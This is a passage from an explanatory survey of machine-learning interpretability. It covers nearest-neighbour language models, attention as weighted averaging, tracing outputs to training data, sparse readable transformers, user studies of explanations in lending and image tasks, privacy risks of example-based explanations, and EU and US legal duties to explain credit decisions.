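The list of neighbours explains only part of the model's output, because with λ at 0.25, three-quarters of the weight goes to the network's own prediction. The list is also very long, since an answer of 100 tokens involves 102,400 retrieved passages. Khandelwal and colleagues found that eight neighbours per token still gave a large improvement, though more neighbours worked better.

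The passages may also matter less than they seem to. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining two of the network's internal representations achieved 55% of the improvement without retrieving any text. Approximate searches even gave better predictions than exact ones. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, found that kNN-LMs do well on tasks that depend on memory but struggle to combine several pieces of information, often failing even with perfect retrieval.

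Storage is another obstacle. *MLP Memory* (2025) reports that the store for the 103-million-token Wikipedia collection takes up nearly 500 gigabytes, even with a small language model. At that rate, a trillion tokens would need about five petabytes, though compression can reduce this greatly. *MLP Memory* replaces the store with a second neural network that imitates the neighbours' predictions. This saves space and time but leaves no passages to show the user, so here the gain in efficiency did mean losing the case-level explanation.

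Recent work also uses kNN-LM as a research tool. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) adds it to two versions of GPT-2, an older language model, to study how they handle grammar with rare words. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses kNN-LM to estimate which parts of a supplied text support each token of an answer.

### Attention as a weighted average

Modern language models are transformers, and they already contain something like a nearest-neighbour vote. In a step called attention, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, it compares that token's query q with the key kᵢ of each earlier token and averages their values vᵢ:

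output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

A value gets more weight the more closely its key matches the query. Most models also rescale the products q·k. ModernNCA's formula has the same form, but it sets the weights from distances and averages labels instead of values.

This similarity may help explain in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. A user might give it three film reviews labelled positive or negative and ask for the label of a fourth. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, compare this to

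ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢK(x, xᵢ) / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where yᵢ is the label of example i and K measures its similarity to the new case x. If the three reviews have similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the fourth, and the first and third are positive, the predicted chance of a positive label is 70%. Han and colleagues prove that an ideal statistical learner comes to behave like this formula as the number of examples grows. They also found that the attention and internal features of real language models matched its behaviour.

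*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes induction heads, attention units that look for earlier text similar to the current text and predict what followed it. Their predictions resemble those of an old statistical method that counts which words followed the last word, the last two words and so on, then combines the counts.

These results make in-context learning easier to understand, but they don't make a large model interpretable. The language model that Khandelwal and colleagues used is tiny by current standards, but it has 16 layers with 16 attention units each. With 3,072 tokens of context, it computes nearly 800,000 attention weights just to update the last token. After the first layer, each value it averages mixes information from several tokens, so it isn't a label or a single word, and further computation changes it between attention steps.

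The average also covers only the text in the prompt, not the training text that determined how the network computes its queries, keys and values. Unlike KernelICL, a language model that merely behaves like an average of labels provides no exact list of the cases behind a prediction.

### Text that resembles an answer and text that caused it

Plain k-NN bases its prediction on the stored cases most similar to the new one, so finding those cases also shows what determined the prediction. In a language model, the training texts most similar to an output in wording or meaning may not be the ones that caused it. Here, a text caused an output if the model would have produced something else had the text been left out of training.

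*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a language model's output to matching passages among trillions of training tokens. This requires access to the training text, which many companies keep secret. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) explains that OLMoTrace uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. The computer can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions. OLMoTrace looks for the longest passages that match word for word, then ranks the documents containing them by how many words they share with the output.

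Exact matching fails when the wording changes. The same paper tested searches for the source of computer code whose variables had been renamed. With snippets of seven tokens, OLMoTrace did better than a competing method, because many of these snippets contained no renamed variable. With longer snippets it did much worse, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents share.

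Even when OLMoTrace finds matches, they may not be in the part of an answer that matters most to the user. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B, a model with open training data. Little of the output matched the training text word for word. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. The low share for the decision is partly expected, because a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning, but the matches are still little help in explaining why the model decided as it did.

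A training text that matches a model's answer may not have caused it. If 500 training documents state that Paris is the capital of France, a search can find all of them, but removing any one would probably not change the model's answer, because the other 499 remain. A text can also affect an answer without sharing a phrase with it, for example if the model learned a style of argument or a method of calculation from the text.

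The most direct way to measure a text's effect on a model is to retrain the model without that text. Geirhos and colleagues note that doing this for each image in ImageNet would mean training 1.28 million models. Retraining is even less practical for a large language model, so researchers estimate the effects instead.

*TRAK* (2023) applies one such method to "fact tracing", the task of finding the training examples that cause a language model to state a fact. The test takes a trained model, trains it further on short summaries, and uses only facts the model got right afterwards but not before, so the summaries probably supplied them. This is a more meaningful test than looking for matching words, but it only covers facts learned from a small, known addition to the training data. Most of what a large model can do comes from its original training, where many texts may contribute to the same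 answer.

### Building a readable language model

Researchers have also tried to make the network itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. Each unit is connected to only a few others, which makes it easier to follow what it does.

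The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit, or group of connected units, that could do the task on its own. They fixed every other unit at its average value and required a loss of at most 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall performance. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that the model used it.

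One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention unit later uses the first unit's output to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's output, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, so the average is higher inside a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised from reading the circuit that this method should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. In experiments, the model did make more mistakes as lists got longer, and so did ordinary networks of similar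 ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these readable, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of similar ability. Setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the approach to produce a readable model as capable as the leading ones.

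The circuits also explain only selected behaviour. Gao and colleagues studied three tasks in detail, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each task took a researcher about a day. More complicated behaviour would probably need far larger circuits. As a partial solution, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with connections that translate between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model, the ordinary model's prediction changed as expected. They describe these results as preliminary.

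Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". They counted a rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

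| Model | Training text | Share of weights that are zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues | Python code | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from a 2026 study by Drori | simple stories | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary version of Drori's model | simple stories | almost none | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | varied text | almost none | 0.4% |

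The two versions of Drori's model give the fairest comparison, because they have the same design and training text. Sparsity made reliable rules about six times as common, but roughly nine in ten of the remaining weights still had none. Reliable rules were more common among the weights with the largest effects, covering about a quarter of them in the sparse models. A reliable rule identifies when a weight matters, but a person would still have to work out how thousands of weights combine to produce a prediction.

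## What people can do with an inspectable model

A lender may want a readable model so that staff can predict what it will do, notice its mistakes and make better decisions with it. An applicant may want one to contest a refusal. Experiments show fairly clearly that a very small model is easier to predict, but the evidence that readability helps with the other tasks is much weaker.

### Predicting the model's output

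Slack and colleagues had people work through models by hand. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues instead studied people who used a model as an adviser. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of apartments, mostly on the Upper West Side of New York, with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used eight features, and the other used only floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

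People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions. They only had to remember $1,000 per square foot, $350,000 per bathroom and a constant. In a pilot, some participants seem to have learned the rule, because their own estimates moved towards the model's before they saw its prediction. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing, behind those who saw no weights. Showing them how the model worked made it harder for them to predict, even though most researchers would call an eight-term linear model interpretable.

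In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) found no advantage for readable models over black boxes in two studies of 168 people each. In one, people who worked in education used models that predicted which pupils would fail; in the other, people who worked in property used models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one readable model, either a tree diagram or a linear formula, and one black box, with or without a SHAP chart of each feature's contribution. They had to predict the model's output for one case and name its most important feature. On average, neither task showed a significant difference between the two kinds of model, and people rated the readable ones as more confusing.

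People often misread the tree. Many chose the feature in the top question when asked which feature was most important, whether or not it was right.

These results are weaker evidence against readable models than they first appear. Everyone received a list of how important each feature was to the model overall, so even black-box users knew something about their model. People could also rely on what they knew about schools or houses. A teacher can guess that a model will flag a pupil with several past failures without seeing the model. Each person answered only one question of each kind per model, and some misunderstood the question about the most important feature. The studies do show that people with relevant experience may predict a model's output in an ordinary case about as well without seeing how it works.

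### Noticing mistakes

The linear model in the apartment study adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. To test whether people would correct the model's mistakes on unusual cases, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than people who could not.

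This happened in the first two experiments, which had 2,000 participants in total, and again in the fourth. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It also largely disappeared in the fourth when a message pointed out the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who were busy reading the weights overlooked the apartment itself. A lender could cheaply apply both remedies by asking loan officers for their own view first and flagging unusual applications.

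Reading the weights did help the researchers. They designed the unusual apartments because they could see how much weight the model gave to bathrooms. Analysts of the pneumonia model similarly found a flaw by looking at its asthma term. So a readable model can help someone who examines it carefully before use, even if it distracts someone working through cases one at a time.

People might find similar cases easier to use than weights. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to judge whether a neural network had labelled photos correctly. Everyone saw the photo, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the parts of the photo that mattered most, while others saw the three nearest training images with the predicted label. The study used two sets of photos, one of everyday categories from ImageNet and one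 of 120 dog breeds.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, neighbours helped people more than heat maps did. For example, a user who sees that real lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern can tell that the bird in the photo isn't one. On the dog photos, neighbours made people's judgements worse. The network mislabelled about 67% of the test photos, so a person who rejected every label would have been right more often than any group was on the dog photos.

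Half of the mislabelled photos had been altered slightly to fool the network, and these photos caused most of the harm. The neighbours of an altered photo often showed a breed almost identical to the real one, so people accepted the wrong label. On unaltered dog photos, weighted to match how often the network is normally right, people who saw neighbours judged 82.9% correctly, compared with 81.1% for a simple rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence. Similar cases therefore seem to help people who can already see which differences matter. A loan officer knows more about borrowers than most people know about dog breeds, but a new employee might not.

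The nearest cases may not be the best ones to show. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 English speakers to check a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the 36 readings were wrong. One group saw the three nearest training images with the predicted label. The other saw three images chosen because they looked typical of that label in the regions that mattered most. People who saw the typical images judged 70% of the readings correctly and took about 13 seconds per digit, compared with 65% and about 16 seconds for those who saw the nearest ones.

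When a network misreads a digit, the error is easier to see beside a typical image of the predicted digit, because the two look less alike. The nearest image of the predicted digit tends to share whatever oddity caused the error. This is a problem for k-NN, because the nearest cases determine its prediction. If a lender shows loan officers typical defaulters instead, they may catch more errors, but they can no longer see from the list why the model made its prediction.

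Neither experiment tested a k-NN model. The networks made their predictions without the neighbours, and the lists left out cases with other labels. A k-NN model's list would include any neighbours with other labels, which could warn a user that the prediction was uncertain.

### Making better decisions

In the first apartment experiments, people with any version of the model estimated typical prices better than people with no model. Showing people how the two-feature version worked did not improve their estimates, and they would have done better by copying its predictions.

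Cau and Spano found much the same with loans. Each of their six groups had 48 people, who accepted or rejected eight applications. One group had no help, and another saw only an AI's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. The other four also saw an explanation: the three nearest past applicants, a chart of feature contributions, a rule, or three counterfactuals. No group was significantly more accurate than the others by the strict standard they had set in advance. Counterfactuals came closest to improving accuracy, although people found them harder to understand than feature contributions.

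Eleven participants described the nearest applicants as a quick, easy way to compare applications, and eleven said they lacked detail or were hard to trust. Participants saw the AI's prediction for each nearest applicant instead of the actual outcome, so they could not check the AI against what had happened. They also had little experience of lending, and the AI was wrong on three of the eight applications, far more often than its stated accuracy of 83% would suggest.

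In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with a model's prediction. The error fell to 14.3 days when they also saw the model's explanation, which matched parts of the scan to parts of training images, in the style of ProtoPNet. With ten participants, that further drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The model's own error was 9.4 days.

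Results varied widely between clinicians, and some did worse with explanations. Those who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve. But nothing that Nicolson and colleagues knew beforehand, such as a clinician's age or clinical experience, predicted who would benefit. Explanations also made the clinicians slightly more confident without increasing their trust in the model. The results may have been mixed because the model compared images differently from the way clinicians estimate age by eye.

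Better decisions do not prove that people have understood the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reports a reanalysis of an experiment in which people tried to identify deceptive texts. Both the two nearest examples and a heat map of important words improved their decisions. A heat map that highlighted words at random also helped, although it contained no information about the model. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. A study that compares an explanation only with no explanation can't rule this out.

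Most participants in this research are members of the public with only a small payment at stake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such studies, warns that their results may not apply to the systems' actual users, and that many studies use simulated AI. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue strongly for explaining tabular models through typical examples, but they acknowledge that the benefits remain largely unproven in demanding real work. They also note that people take in a picture at a glance but must read a row of 500 columns one value at a time. The good results for neighbours on ImageNet may therefore not carry over to loan tables.

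### Contesting a decision

None of these experiments asked people to challenge a decision about themselves. An applicant challenging a decision has different needs from a loan officer. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* says a refused applicant might want an explanation either to strengthen the next application or to show that the decision rested on a false premise.

A short rule lets people contest both a decision and the rule behind it. If a lender refuses everyone whose debt exceeds 30% of income, an applicant can check the recorded figure, prove that it should be 25% and know that the correction will change the result. They can also argue that 30% is an unreasonable limit. A drawback of publishing the rule is that people can learn to satisfy it without becoming safer borrowers. Lipton gives the example of someone who improves their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while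 spending as much as before.

A list of similar borrowers is less useful to the applicant. They could argue that the comparison is unfair, say because one borrower lost a job in a recession. But they can't check whether that borrower's default was a clerical error, because only the lender and the borrower have the file. The list also doesn't show what the applicant would have to change.

Counterfactuals do show this, but the closest one only just changes the prediction, so a small change in the applicant's circumstances could reverse it. Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest that a typical accepted applicant may be a safer target. That target is also further away, so an applicant might make changes that the lender did not require.

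### When the explanation is someone else's record

Showing neighbours can expose private information about real people, a risk that showing weights or rules mostly avoids. A refused loan applicant who asks why might receive the income, debts and repayment history of three strangers. Removing the names offers limited protection, because in a small town someone may recognise a 41-year-old who earns $52,000 and has spent eight years in the same job.

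People can also search for a particular record. Suppose a lender's website shows the nearest past borrower for any application. Someone who knows a colleague's age, income and time in the job could enter those details. A perfect match would suggest that the colleague had borrowed from this lender, and would show whether they had repaid. Even if the website hides the neighbours, with k = 1 the prediction for an exact copy of a stored record is that record's own label, which reveals the outcome. With more neighbours, each label has less influence on the prediction. Borrowers who are hubs face a greater risk because they appear in the explanations of many unrelated applicants.

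Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that using real records as examples creates severe privacy risks under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Several remedies exist, and each affects how far a person can trace a prediction to its sources.

One option is to use prototypes, a small set of representative cases. If the model still predicts from the whole table and the lender merely displays the nearest prototype, the explanation no longer shows the cases that decided the prediction. If the lender rebuilds the model to predict only from the prototypes, the explanation is exact again, but the model no longer uses the other borrowers' records and may be less accurate. In both cases, using real borrowers' records as prototypes protects most borrowers' privacy but repeatedly exposes the few whose records are chosen.

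Another remedy is to average several borrowers into one artificial case. This hides individuals only if the group is large enough. If an average covers three people, anyone who knows two of their incomes can work out the third. A related idea is to describe a group by ranges, such as income between $15,000 and $25,000 with debt above $5,000. Karolczak and Stefanowski favour such descriptions because they are easier to understand than whole rows, though they say no general method yet finds them reliably in tables.

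For stronger protection, Karolczak and Stefanowski propose synthetic prototypes with differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where the lender chooses ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11. Adding carefully measured random noise while generating the prototypes can achieve this.

One of k-NN's main attractions is that correcting a single record can change a prediction. Differential privacy conflicts with this because it ensures that no single record makes much difference. If the model predicts from the synthetic cases, a person can still see which of them produced the prediction, but can't trace them back to real loans.

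A lender can avoid part of this conflict by giving different people different explanations. Loan officers and auditors who already have access to past files can see the real neighbours, while the applicant receives reasons based on features. The applicant then has to trust that those reasons describe the model correctly, unless a regulator or court checks them.

### What the law asks for

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated credit decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The EU's highest court ruled that the company responsible must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, so that the person can challenge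 the decision.

The Court held that merely handing over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this duty. It suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, a kind of counterfactual. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing rights.

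In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just tell them that they failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the lender scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

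Suppose an applicant has an income of $35,000, debt of 45% and one year in the job. The linear model from the first loan table, 2 + 0.02 × income − 0.1 × debt + 0.1 × years, gives a score of −1.7, so the lender refuses the loan. One method that the commentary accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average for all applicants. The averages here come from the six people in that table.

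| Factor | This applicant | Average | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($ thousand) | 35 | 45.2 | −0.20 |
| Debt (% of income) | 45 | 31 | −1.40 |
| Years in job | 1 | 4.2 | −0.32 |

The main reason is debt, followed by time in the job. Sending the applicant only the formula would probably not satisfy the American rule, because the formula does not single out these reasons. In the EU, a formula this short might be intelligible enough with a plain explanation, since the Court objected to complex formulas. The lender would be safer adding that the model would have predicted repayment if debt had been below 28% of income.

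A list of similar borrowers alone would probably fail both tests. "Three people like you defaulted" is not a factor in the applicant's own record, and does not show how the lender used the applicant's data. It also discloses other people's data. A lender that uses k-NN could instead explain that it compares applicants with past borrowers on certain features, then name the features that mattered most and a change that would have altered the result. The distance measure determines how hard it is to find the smallest such change. When a neural network selects the neighbours, the lender needs a separate method to identify the reasons, as with any other black box.
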